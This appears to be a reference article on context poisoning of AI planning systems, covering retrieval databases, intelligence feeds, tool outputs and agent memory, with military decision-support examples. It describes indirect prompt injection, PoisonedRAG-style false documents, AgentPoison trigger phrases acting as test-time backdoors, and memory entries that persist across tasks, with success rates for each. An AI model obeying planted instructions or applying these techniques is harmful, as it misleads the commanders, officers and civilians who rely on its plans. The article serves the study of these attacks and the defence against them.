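# Poisoning of retrieval databases, intelligence feeds and tool outputs in AI planning systems

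## How a planning system uses documents, feeds and tools

An AI planning system is software that uses an AI model to gather information and then propose or carry out a sequence of actions towards a goal. Delivery firms use these systems to schedule vehicles, and armed forces use them to sort intelligence and draft options for commanders. A system that only recommends actions and leaves the formal decision to a human is usually called a decision-support system.

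A planning system's model contains very little of what the system needs to know about the present situation. The system looks up the rest in stored documents, takes it from feeds of incoming reports, or gets it from other programs. Someone who can alter that material can sometimes change the plan without changing the model. The general term for this is context poisoning, and it exploits the documents, feeds and tools that planning systems need to be useful.

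### Weights and context

Most recent planning systems have a large language model at their centre. What the model writes depends on its weights and its context. The weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training fixes and that determine how the model responds to any input. The context is everything the model reads while producing one response: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents, reports from feeds, the outputs of tools and notes saved from earlier work. If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $c$ for the context, the model draws its response $y$ from a probability distribution

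$$y \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid c\,)$$

Changing the model's weights $\theta$ takes further training or access to its files, but a new document or message is enough to change the context $c$, which changes with every request. A model whose training ended last year can therefore plan around a road that closed this morning, and two copies with identical weights can recommend opposite things if their contexts differ.

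The context reaches the model as one sequence. Developers mark which parts are instructions and which are reference material. The model is trained to follow these marks, but no separate mechanism guarantees that it will. The sequence also has a maximum length, so the system has to select what to include.

### A convoy and two roads

In this fictional example, a relief agency has to send twelve trucks of medical supplies to a hospital. A northern road and a southern road lead there. The agency's planning system uses an archive of road surveys, a feed of patrol reports and a tool that estimates travel times.

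| Source | What the system gets from it | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Archive of road surveys | Reports on surfaces, bridges and load limits, going back several years | Surveyors from the agency and two partner charities upload files; an archivist can edit or delete any of them |
| Feed of patrol reports | Short messages on road conditions, arriving all day | Patrol leaders, from their phones; radio operators, who type in what they hear |
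| Travel-time tool | Driving time for a given route, vehicle and hour | The company that runs the tool, and the firms that supply its map data |

None of the people in the right-hand column can change the model's weights, and the logistics officer who will approve the plan cannot write to any of the three sources.

### One planning cycle

The cycle begins when the officer asks the software, by typing, which road the trucks should take tomorrow to arrive before dark. The software adds the agency's standing instructions to this request, for example to prefer the quicker road unless a load limit or a patrol report rules it out.

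Next comes retrieval. The archive holds thousands of surveys, far too many for the context, so the system fetches the few most relevant to the question. A store that a system searches in this way is a retrieval database. A second, smaller model, the encoder, has already turned every survey into a vector, a list of numbers that places the text as a point in a space where texts on similar subjects lie close together. It now does the same to the question. Writing $E$ for the encoder, $q$ for the question and $d$ for a document, a common measure of closeness is the cosine similarity:

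$$\operatorname{sim}(q,d)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(d)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(d)\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the lengths of the two vectors, so that only their direction counts. The score runs from −1 to 1. From the whole archive $D$ the system then takes the $k$ documents with the highest scores:

$$R_k(q)=\underset{S\subseteq D,\;|S|=k}{\arg\max}\;\sum_{d\in S}\operatorname{sim}(q,d)$$

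Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the question be (0.8, 0.6), a survey of the northern bridge (0.6, 0.8), a survey of the southern road surface (1, 0) and an old ferry timetable (0, 1). All four vectors have length 1, so the documents' scores are their dot products with the question, which are 0.96, 0.80 and 0.60. With $k=2$, the two surveys enter the context and the timetable is left out, so it has no effect on this request.

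The similarity score measures only closeness of subject, not whether a document is true, how old it is or who wrote it. A mistaken survey of the northern bridge would score about as well as an accurate one. Many developers add separate filters for age and authorship.

The system then reads the feed, a continuing stream of sensor readings or human reports. Here the software copies the last day's patrol messages into the context. Other systems monitor a feed continuously and start a new cycle whenever something important arrives. Sensor feeds usually need another program to turn video or radar returns into a short description that the planning model can use. Feeds are useful because their information is recent, but this also means people have had little time to check it.

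To get driving times, the model makes a tool call, a short structured request that names the tool and gives the route, vehicle type and departure hour. The surrounding software passes the request to the outside program and pastes the answer, called the tool output, into the model's context. The model then continues from there. It receives "4 h 10 min" but has no access to the map data or the calculation behind that figure.

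Many systems connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. With MCP, developers no longer have to write a separate connector for every pairing of system and tool. A tool's provider runs a small server that lists the available tools and describes each one in plain language. The planning system adds these descriptions to the model's context so that the model can choose the right tool for the task. However, the provider writes the descriptions, and MCP has security weaknesses of its own.

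The model now drafts a plan. According to the surveys, the northern bridge carries 30 tonnes, and the heaviest truck weighs 18. Patrols report both roads open, with a queue at a market town in the south. The tool gives 4 hours 10 minutes for the northern road and 5 hours 30 minutes for the southern. The draft sends the convoy by the northern road at seven in the morning and keeps the southern road as the fallback. In practice, the model rarely completes these steps in a single pass. A ford mentioned in a survey may lead to another search and then another tool call, and a complicated task can take dozens of such rounds.

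The officer who reviews the draft knows the region and would certainly question a plan that took trucks through a river. She is less likely to notice a wrong load limit, because she would have to open the survey to see the figure and visit the bridge to test it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns commanders about automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily, and about language models that present wrong information so confidently that people accept it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, go further and argue that military systems of this kind "structure the decision space before the human enters it". The convoy officer, for example, chooses between two roads using three facts that the system selected.

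Once she approves, the system may save a note to itself, such as "northern bridge suitable for loaded trucks". The note goes into agent memory, a store of text that the system writes during one task and retrieves in later ones, often by the same similarity search. Saving a note does not change the model's weights. Only the system writes to this store directly, but the bridge note came from a survey, so whoever wrote the survey also indirectly influenced the memory.

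### Military systems built this way

A military staff goes through a longer version of the same cycle. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides planning into mission analysis, the development of possible courses of action, the analysis of those courses by wargame or simulation, and a decision. Alongside these steps, the staff studies the terrain and the enemy to forecast what the enemy will probably do. The plan depends heavily on that forecast, and Park, Shim and Kim note that manoeuvre plans based on a wrong one may fail and put troops at greater risk.

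Rosen and Anderson-Samways give a plausible, illustrative scenario in which a decision-support system handles a targeting task. Its agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, combine intercepted enemy communications, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts by civilians who have seen troops moving. The system presents a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options. When new intelligence suggests that the target is about to leave, the analyst asks for an option that uses only aircraft or weapons already nearby. The system returns one with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate of civilian harm, and officers and a military lawyer then weigh the choice. One of the system's three sources, social media, is open to anyone with a phone.

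In June 2026 the US Department of War (also known as the Department of Defense) launched Agent Network, a system that closely fits this description. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its agents continuously scan defence intelligence and operational systems and turn the results into options for commanders "within seconds". The department states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets and that commanders make every decision, which makes it a decision-support system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets, so Agent Network falls into this gap.

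Agent Network builds on work by the companies Lumbra and Palantir. Palantir also develops the Maven Smart System, a government-owned platform that is older and much better documented. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported in September that the number of users had doubled from about 50,000 in January, as the war with Iran drove demand. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) gives the officials' figure of more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of that campaign, an average of at least one every three minutes. This average gives an idea of the pace at which human review has to operate, but not of the time each reviewer had, because many people were working in parallel.

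Maven's reach has kept growing since the summer. By Stanley's count, it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). It also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). As one platform replaces several, more decisions depend on the same pool of data. In October the Marine Corps extended access to all its commands, and by the end of November Poland had signed a contract for the system (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

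### What is public about their inputs

The broad categories of input to these systems are public. Terrill lists intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps among Maven's feeds, and officials told the press that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025) describes a platform that aggregates data from command-and-control systems across the services. For Agent Network, the department has described the inputs only as "defense intelligence and operational systems".

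These accounts omit the details that matter most for context poisoning: which databases the software uses, how it picks what a model will read, and who can add or change an entry. Harper's 100,000 users may not all be able to enter data, since some may only have permission to read it. Park and colleagues met the same difficulty across several countries and concluded that secrecy makes the maturity of military planning systems hard to judge from outside. The department itself may also lack a full picture. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, an intelligence security official not directly involved in Agent Network said that many defence offices were starting to deploy agents and that keeping track of how each one performs was a major challenge.

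Marine units' own reports are the input with the fullest public description. The U.S. Marine Corps (2026) announced that from 7 July all operational reporting would go through ODIN, an application inside Maven. Units used to write situation reports as prose, and each level of command merged the reports from below by hand. Units now enter structured data, some of which ODIN draws automatically from other official databases, and AI combines the entries into one picture of personnel, equipment and supplies. The data in this feed therefore comes from Marine units and whoever maintains those databases. Fixed fields leave less room for stray text than prose does, but they can still hold false numbers. The Corps intends ODIN to be its "single source of truth" for operational data, and it ends the merging by hand that put each report in front of a person at every level.

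Data can also enter from less protected networks. Until October the Marine Corps could use Maven only on the military's network for secret material, but its staff may now use it on any network they are authorised to access. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time* (2026) describes exercises in March 2026 in which Maven combined data from multiple sources to speed up fire missions. An Army special forces group passed targeting data from a commercial network, across classification levels, to a Marine weapons platform. At a second site, data platforms received unclassified data and sent it at machine speed to more highly classified systems. The Corps did not describe what checks the data went through on the way.

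## What counts as planting conditional behaviour at inference time

A wrong grid reference in a stream of targeting data could come from a typing mistake, an enemy's lie or an accurate sighting of a wooden decoy. Because the plan built on it goes wrong in the same way each time, a definition of context poisoning has to rest on how the error got in and who put it there, not on the damage.

### The definition

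Inference is the use of a finished model, as opposed to its training. For the definition it helps to separate the user's request $q$ from the rest of the context $c$, because different people control the two:

$$y=f(\theta,q,c),\qquad c=g(q,W)$$

Here $W$ is everything in the system's sources: documents, feed reports, tool outputs, tool descriptions and saved notes. The function $g$ is the software, including the similarity search, that selects from $W$ what the model will read for this request. The developer's standing instructions are also in $c$, but they come from outside $W$. Because the model draws its answers at random, "the same output" means the same probability for each possible answer.

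An attacker poisons the context by changing $W$ to $W'$ and leaving $\theta$, $q$ and $g$ alone. The change puts in false content or a planted instruction, and its purpose is to alter the output for at least some requests. Those requests form the trigger:

$$T=\{\,q : f(\theta,q,g(q,W'))\neq f(\theta,q,g(q,W))\,\}$$

The planted behaviour is conditional if some requests lie outside $T$. A weight-level backdoor, by contrast, replaces $\theta$ with $\theta'$.

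Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, use nearly the same model. They treat an agent as a function of a query and an environment, and their adversary changes the answer by altering the environment, without access to the weights or the developer's instructions. Their definition covers only successful attacks, while the one used here also includes failed attempts. This follows *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of attack detectors that separates the presence of an injected instruction from the success of the attack. A false survey therefore counts as poisoned even if no question ever retrieves it and the attack success rate is zero.

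The word "poisoning" has no settled meaning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) reserve it for interference with a model's training. Researchers who study retrieval use it for tampering with databases that a trained model reads. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) defines data poisoning as an attack on training, but its summary includes "upstream knowledge repositories" among the targets.

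### Where the condition comes from

Suppose someone adds a false survey to the relief agency's archive, giving the northern bridge a load limit of 15 tonnes instead of 30. If its vector is (0.8, 0.6), the same as the convoy question's, it scores 1.00, ahead of the true bridge survey at 0.96 and the survey of the southern road at 0.80. With $k=2$, the false survey enters the context and pushes out the southern survey. The model now has two conflicting load limits for the bridge and no information about the southern road's surface.

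A colleague then asks about the ferry, and the question's vector is (0, 1). The timetable scores 1.00, the true bridge survey 0.80 and the false one 0.60, so the system doesn't retrieve the false survey. The model receives the same text as it would have before the attack, and its weights are unchanged, so its answer has exactly the same probabilities. Even when the system does retrieve the false figure, it affects the answer only if it is relevant to the decision, and a convoy of 12-tonne trucks would probably still take the northern road.

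Poisoned feeds and tool outputs also take effect only under certain conditions. A false patrol message can affect only plans that draw on the feed while the message is recent enough to be included. A falsified travel time matters only if the model calls the tool for an affected route. Tool descriptions are an exception, because the model reads them before it calls anything. A poisoned description can influence every request while the tool stays connected. *SPA* (2026), a proposal for securing agents that work across many queries, treats tool descriptions as a separate point of attack.

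Triggers also differ in breadth. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 64 papers on attacks against systems that use retrieval. In 33 of them, the attacker has a fixed target, such as a question known in advance. In the other 31, the attacker seeks a wider effect, such as influencing the response to any later question about a certain topic. One of the attacks uses a passage designed to be retrieved for unseen questions in any field, which is also context poisoning but is hardly conditional.

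In a weight-level backdoor, the condition is stored in the altered weights $\theta'$. According to Fendley and colleagues, the earliest backdoors in language models reacted to a string such as "cf", while later ones can react to a sentence's syntax or to a subject such as politics. A topic can therefore be the trigger in either kind of attack, but the attacker's work differs. The altered weights take part in every response, so the attacker has to keep the model behaving normally when the trigger is absent, which researchers measure as "clean performance". NIST adds that the trigger must be rare in ordinary use, or users will become suspicious.

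Someone who poisons a document needs no extra work to keep behaviour normal elsewhere, and the trigger can be an everyday question. But the attacker has less control, because a newer survey, a smaller $k$ or a filter on authorship can disable the trigger before anyone has noticed the attack.

### False content and planted instructions

The false survey works if the model treats it as accurate. An attacker might instead leave the true figure of 30 tonnes in place and add a sentence telling any software that reads the file to send the trucks south, which works if the model follows that instruction.

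*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) first described planted instructions as a threat and named it "indirect prompt injection". Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would prompt the model directly. Greshake's team placed instructions in material that an application would read on another person's behalf, and demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chatbot and on code-completion tools. They likened processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code.

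The term is now standard, though its scope varies. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct injection by the user, indirect injection through external resources, and supply-chain injection through retrieval databases or training data. It groups retrieval databases with training data because developers tend to trust both more than they trust a tool's output. The definition used here separates the two because poisoned training data changes $\theta$ and a poisoned database does not.

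Planted instructions work because language models receive instructions and data in one sequence. NIST compares this flaw to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending commands and values to the database separately, but this doesn't stop a clerk from entering the wrong date of birth. If language models had the same separation and never obeyed a sentence in a retrieved document, the survey with the added sentence would be harmless. The survey with the false load limit would still work as well as before, because the model would be using the figure as the developer intended. *SPA* describes a financial version, in which an agent carries out the user's steps in the right order but sends the money to a bank account that an attacker supplied.

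No such separation exists yet. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reviews the available defences against prompt injection and finds that they reduce the risk only partially. Detectors that look for instructions also have few cues when the wording is ordinary. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested the classifier Prompt Guard 2 on pairs of professional emails that differed in a single clause and contained none of the usual phrases for overriding a model's orders. The classifier scored 0.59 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A wrong number in a table gives such a classifier even fewer cues. Xu and colleagues similarly conclude that detecting injections or training the model to resist them does not by itself prevent the poisoning of a retrieval database. Preventing it requires controls on what enters the database and where it came from.

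Developers also cannot shut out all untrusted input. Wang and colleagues found that many defences do well in tests by suppressing information from the agent's surroundings, then fail on tasks where the agent is supposed to act on that information. A convoy planner that ignored patrol reports would be safe from false ones, but it would also miss a true report of a flooded road and could send trucks into the water. Deferring to outside sources makes a model fabricate less but exposes it more to other people's fabrications, which Zhan and colleagues call the "Grounding Paradox".

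Some texts are hard to classify. For example, a survey might include the rule that vehicles over 15 tonnes must use the southern road, which is both a claim about the regulations and an order. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* criticises the idea of "instructions embedded in data" on similar grounds, because agents on long tasks have to deal with many parties, and users often want them to act on requests in emails. A workable test is whether the text would still mislead a model that treated it purely as information. An invented rule would, so it counts as false content even if it is phrased as an order.

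The test also covers a trap built by Zhan and colleagues, who inserted made-up papers into a citation network so that the references led in circles. GPT-4o (2024 version) entered the trap in 94.6% of runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) in 25.3%. This too is false content, because the agents followed the links after mistaking invented references for real ones, even though they lost only time and did not have to reach a false conclusion about the subject of their research.

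### Jailbreaks, propaganda and other neighbours

Several better-known acts resemble context poisoning and can lead to the same bad plan.

| Act | What changes | Who is responsible | Intended target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context poisoning | The sources, $W$ | Someone who can influence a source | A model, through its context |
| Jailbreaking | The request, $q$ | The user | The model's restrictions |
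| Training-data poisoning | The weights, $\theta$, by way of the training set | Someone who can influence the training data | A model, through its training |
| Propaganda | What people read and watch | A state, party or movement | People |
| Military deception | Whatever the enemy can observe | Armed forces | An enemy commander |
| Honest error | Often the sources, $W$ | Someone careless or unlucky | None |

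NIST separates attacks on generative AI by what the attacker controls, and its categories match the symbols well. Query access is control over $q$, and "resource control" is control over $W$. An attacker can reach $\theta$ through the training data or by modifying the model. NIST also notes that a jailbreaker is the system's main user, whereas in indirect prompt injection the user is often the victim. Greshake and colleagues describe a case in between, in which a web page secretly adds text to a passage that a visitor copies and pastes into a chatbot. The attacker's text is then part of $q$, so this falls outside context poisoning even though the user, like the convoy officer, is innocent.

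Hershkovitz observes that influence operations depend on people consuming the manipulated material, while someone who relies on a poisoned system may never see it. One false article can be meant both to influence readers and to poison a system. If its author wrote only for human readers and a planning system happened to retrieve it, it lacks the purpose the definition requires, even though it harms the plan in the same way. Outsiders will seldom be able to prove what the author intended.

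Context poisoning overlaps with military deception, which commanders practised long before computers. Deception is defined by its aim, a wrong decision by the enemy, while context poisoning is defined by its route. An operation that misleads a headquarters by feeding its planning software false reports is both. Hershkovitz describes a similar mixture at the training stage, where a human agent inside a foreign laboratory or a contractor inserts poisoned data by hand.

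### Hard cases

Suppose a drone photographs an inflatable tank in a field. The image is accurate and nobody has altered it, but recognition software writes "tank" into a feed, as the decoy's owner intended. This fits the definition as false content if the owner was trying to mislead a planning system and its model will read the report. If the only intended viewer is a human analyst, it is deception alone. The attacker changed $W$ by changing the physical scene, which required no password or network connection, and a log of who had edited the feed would show no tampering.

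*AgentLSD* (2026) uses a digital counterpart to test AI agents on security tasks. It plants traps in the material that an agent inspects but leaves the intended solution unchanged, so a change in the agent's behaviour can be attributed to the trap. A painted pattern that makes recognition software label a truck as a tank is slightly different, because a person would still see a truck. NIST calls such an input an adversarial example, a modified sample that makes a model misclassify. The term fits the recognition software's error, but the planning model further along only receives a false report.

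A true but one-sided report mostly does not count. Suppose a partner charity wants the trucks to take the southern road and files a survey listing every defect of the northern one. The survey contains no false statements and no instructions. An omission does count if it makes the record itself false, as when someone removes one entry from a list of all known hazards or deletes the only survey that mentioned a landslide.

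Excluding slanted wording from the definition has a drawback, because slanted wording works. Zhan and colleagues gave five models pairs of claims that were identical except that one was hedged and the other confident. The models wrongly rejected 14.5% of the true claims when they were hedged and 6.8% when they were confident. An attacker could therefore weaken an accurate report by making it sound cautious, at least with those models, which date from 2024. Google DeepMind researchers count emotive or authoritative-sounding content among six kinds of trap for AI agents, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI*. Defenders have good reason to worry about slanted wording, but a definition that included it would class a great many reports by interested parties as attacks.

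A stale record that nobody planted does not fit at all. If a flood has weakened the bridge since the last survey, the old limit of 30 tonnes is as dangerous as one falsified by an enemy, but there is no attacker. Greshake and colleagues mention early search chatbots that made factual mistakes and cited one another without any adversary. But if an adversary learns of the old survey and stops the new one from reaching the archive, $W$ is false because of the adversary's action, and the stale record becomes false content.

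The definition is also harder to apply when a planning system retrieves a false web page today and a developer trains a model on the same page next year. Hershkovitz writes that the boundary between contamination at inference and poisoning in training "collapses" in such cases. It does collapse for the incident, which has one page and one author, but the two mechanisms remain distinct. Today's effect runs through $W$ and fits the definition, while next year's runs through $\theta$ and does not. The trained model has a weight-level backdoor only if it learns hidden behaviour that appears under some condition, not just a false belief. Deleting the page stops new retrievals but does not change the trained model. Hershkovitz's example of material that could take both paths is the Russian-linked Pravda network, which has placed manipulated content in open sources, including some language editions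 of Wikipedia.

An attack stays the same kind however long it lasts. A false note in an agent's memory may mislead the agent for months, but it is still text in $W$ that an administrator can delete.

A tampered retriever can combine a weight-level backdoor with context poisoning. The encoder behind the similarity search has its own weights, and an attacker can train it to rank chosen documents first when a trigger appears in the question. This changes $g$ in the formula. Xu and colleagues list one attack that plants such an association while the retriever is being fine-tuned, and another, TrojanRAG, that combines a compromised retriever with poisoned context. The classification depends on which model is meant. The encoder has a weight-level backdoor, and if it retrieves a false document that the attacker supplied, the planning model is also a victim of context poisoning. If every document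 is genuine and the attacker has rigged only the ranking, there is no context poisoning in the strict sense, but the attacker still controls which documents the planner reads. Inspecting only the planner's weights and the archive's contents would not reveal the rigged ranking.

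## Poisoned retrieval databases and agent memory

A false survey in the relief agency's archive can change the convoy's route only if the similarity search retrieves it for the officer's question and the model then adopts its load limit of 15 tonnes over the true 30. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, called these requirements the retrieval condition and the generation condition, and later studies of poisoned databases have mostly kept the same pair. "RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for systems whose model answers from retrieved documents.

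### Retrieved and adopted

Write $R$ for the event that the system retrieves the poisoned document and $A$ for the event that the model adopts what it says. A document that stays in the archive unread has no effect on the answer, so the attack success rate is a product:

$$P(\text{success})=P(R)\times P(A\mid R)$$

Suppose the search returns the false survey for 90% of questions about the northern road, and the model adopts the false limit in 60% of those cases. The attack then succeeds 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the time. If the search always returned the survey but the model adopted the limit only one time in twenty, the attack would succeed 5% of the time.

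PoisonedRAG tested the two factors separately on one benchmark. When the search returned the attacker's texts every time but they contained no false answer, the system gave the attacker's answer to 3% of the questions. Texts that stated the false answer but were not written to match the question made up about half of what the search returned, and they succeeded for 69% of the questions. Texts that matched the question and stated the false answer succeeded for 97%.

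The second factor depends on what else the model is given alongside the document. Zou and colleagues defined their generation condition for a model given only the poisoned text, and reasoned that a text that met this condition would also be more likely to work alongside other documents. That is plausible, but a false survey that produces the wrong answer on its own may still fail when the model is also given three other surveys that put the limit at 30 tonnes. Much of the later debate about these attacks has been about the effect of other retrieved documents.

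### From five documents to one

PoisonedRAG is now mostly of historical interest because its models date from 2023 or earlier, but its experimental design became standard. The team took 100 factual questions with short answers from Natural Questions, a benchmark whose database comes from Wikipedia, and picked a wrong answer for each. For every question, they added five false texts to the database, which held 2,681,468 genuine ones. The system retrieved five texts per question. The attacker knew the questions in advance and could add texts, but could not see the database or query the model.

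With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. With seven other models, including GPT-4, the rate ranged from 88% to 97%. On two other benchmarks, with databases of 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts, the rates with PaLM 2 were 99% and 91%. Knowing the weights of the encoder, the small model used for the similarity search, made little difference to the attacker's success.

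The size of the database offered almost no protection. The search ranks texts by how closely they match the question, so the millions of texts about other subjects rank too low to be retrieved. Although poisoned texts were rare in the database, they made up 96% of the texts retrieved for these questions. When the system retrieved more than five texts, genuine ones entered the context and the attack's success rate fell.

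Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argued that PoisonedRAG and similar attacks work only when poisoned texts outnumber correct ones among those retrieved, and that real attackers would struggle to arrange this without being noticed. They checked 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset in an unpoisoned system and found that for most of them, fewer than three of the five retrieved texts supported the right answer. Inserting five poisoned texts per question therefore guaranteed a majority.

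The CorruptRAG paper's own results suggest that the criticism goes a little too far. When PoisonedRAG was limited to one text per question, it still succeeded on 52% to 75% of questions in the Natural Questions benchmark, depending on the version of the attack and on which of four GPT models answered. That is much lower than 97%. CorruptRAG also used a single text and reached 85% to 97% on the same benchmark. Unlike PoisonedRAG, it requires the attacker to know the correct answer as well as the question, which would be easy for a bridge with a published load limit.

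A majority of correct texts helps against some false documents. When Zhang and colleagues gave the model additional correct material, the success rate of the single PoisonedRAG text dropped from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's dropped only from 97% to 80%. The content of the false document evidently mattered a good deal, not just the number of correct ones. CorruptRAG's texts also contained no instructions to the model, and a detector that caught 95% of planted instructions in the same tests caught 10% of CorruptRAG's texts.

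*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent study of attacks that add one false document per question. Its attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset across four models. In the same comparison, CorruptRAG's two versions succeeded on 47% to 77%, and PoisonedRAG, also limited to one text, succeeded on 30% to 46%. Under every attack, the search returned at least one poisoned text for every question. The differences therefore probably come mostly from how often the models adopted the false answers, although the retrieval measure also counted poisoned texts written for a different question.

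These percentages need more caution than the older ones. Lu and colleagues searched only part of each database. For Natural Questions, they kept only 115 to 127 genuine passages and added 100 poisoned ones, so nearly half of the passages were false. On the benchmark where they kept the most genuine passages, 9,139, the attack succeeded for 61% to 63% of questions. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the drop cannot be attributed to database size alone. Each figure comes from a single run, and the competing attacks may have faced different sets of questions. Lu and colleagues acknowledge these limits and restrict their conclusions to the set-ups they tested.

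Neither single-document study covers the strongest models of late 2026. ToxicRAG tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and CorruptRAG tested models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations. More capable models may not be more resistant, even though they might be expected to notice when one document contradicts several others. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a multi-document attack on models of up to a trillion parameters and found the larger models more vulnerable.

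### A trigger in the request

In the experiments above, the trigger is a question that the attacker knows in advance. AgentPoison, an attack by Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), instead uses a short phrase that can appear in any request. It exploits agents that, before acting, retrieve records of similar past requests and their own responses to use as examples. The researchers added a few false records that paired the phrase with a harmful action. The agent retrieved these records when a request contained the phrase, and ordinary records otherwise.

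They tested three agents:

| Agent | Records in its database | False records added | Example of a harmful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | About 23,000 past driving decisions | 20 | The car stops suddenly |
| Question answering | About 10,000 Wikipedia passages | 4 | A wrong answer |
| Health records | About 700 past queries | 2 | The agent deletes patient data |

The agents ran on GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 models. When the phrase was present, the search returned only poisoned records in 81% of tests on average. In 63% of tests, the attack had its final effect, such as a collision. Without the phrase, the agents' accuracy fell by less than 1%, so ordinary use would hardly have revealed the problem. The average attack success rate above 80% in the paper's abstract measures retrieval, so 63% is the better guide to harm.

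These averages combine very different results for different models. Once the health-records agent had retrieved the false records, it took the attacker's intended action more than 90% of the time with GPT-3.5 and less than 22% of the time with Llama 3. It is therefore risky to apply any of these numbers to a system that uses a different model.

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval systems, classifies AgentPoison as a "test-time" backdoor, as opposed to a "training-time" backdoor, which is in the model's weights. The two can look identical to the user, because in both cases a certain phrase produces bad behaviour and everything else seems normal.

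AgentPoison requires more of the attacker than PoisonedRAG does. Chen and colleagues assumed write access to part of the database and knowledge of the encoder's weights, though phrases fitted to one encoder often worked on others, including an OpenAI encoder whose weights are secret. The phrase must also appear in the request. The researchers put it there themselves, so their results do not show how often a real user would type it. The phrase did not have to be exact, since the driving agent's search still returned only poisoned records in 66% of tests when another model reworded it, down from 80%. Even so, an attacker who can write to the archive but cannot influence what the convoy officer types would do better with an everyday question as the trigger.

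### False entries in agent memory

Chen and colleagues wrote their false records directly into the database. An agent with memory can store false records for the attacker when it saves notes on poisoned text it has read. In the convoy example, the system might save "northern bridge unsafe for loaded trucks" after reading the false survey once, and that note would remain even if the survey were deleted.

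*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in November, measures how far such an entry spreads across tasks. It contains 155 chains of tasks in office work, travel booking, banking and workplace chat. In each chain, the result of one tool call, usually in the first task, includes a planted instruction, and the agent then continues with ordinary work. Every task begins with a fresh context, so the instruction can reach a later task only through memory. The team mainly tested GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI released this year, with five openly available memory systems.

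The table gives the results in percent for the 93 chains that stayed within one kind of work. "Later tasks affected" is the share of tasks after the poisoned one in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

| Memory system | Instruction stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, improved instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99 | 90 | 23 | 21 | 44 |
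| Graphiti | 98 | 33 | 23 | 8 | 9 |
| Letta | 99 | 65 | 24 | 15 | 46 |
| Mem0 | 61 | 57 | 14 | 8 | 21 |
| Memora | 98 | 86 | 24 | 20 | 30 |

With measured numbers, the product from the start of the section is 0.90 × 0.23 for A-MEM, or 0.21. Four of the five systems stored the instruction almost every time, and the agent acted on it about equally often once it was in the context. Those four differed in how often they retrieved it. Graphiti, for example, can store a poisoned episode word for word, but its search returns short facts about how things are related. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, those facts left out the instruction. Mem0, the fifth system, stored the instruction less often, possibly because it uses a language model to extract facts from each session and drops the rest.

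The last column shows the results after the team used a second model to revise the instruction for each memory system. Letta's figure tripled, mainly because the agent acted on the instruction in 64% of the cases where the search returned it, up from 24%. The search itself returned the instruction only slightly more often. A defender who tested only the simple version would have ranked Letta in the middle of the five systems, but it did worst against the revised version.

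After following the instruction, an agent would also save a record of having done so, and later searches could retrieve this copy. With A-MEM and the simple instruction, about 40% of the poisoned retrievals included such a copy, either alone or with the original entry. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries may make the instruction look like an established rule. Because of these copies, deleting the original entry does not necessarily remove the behaviour.

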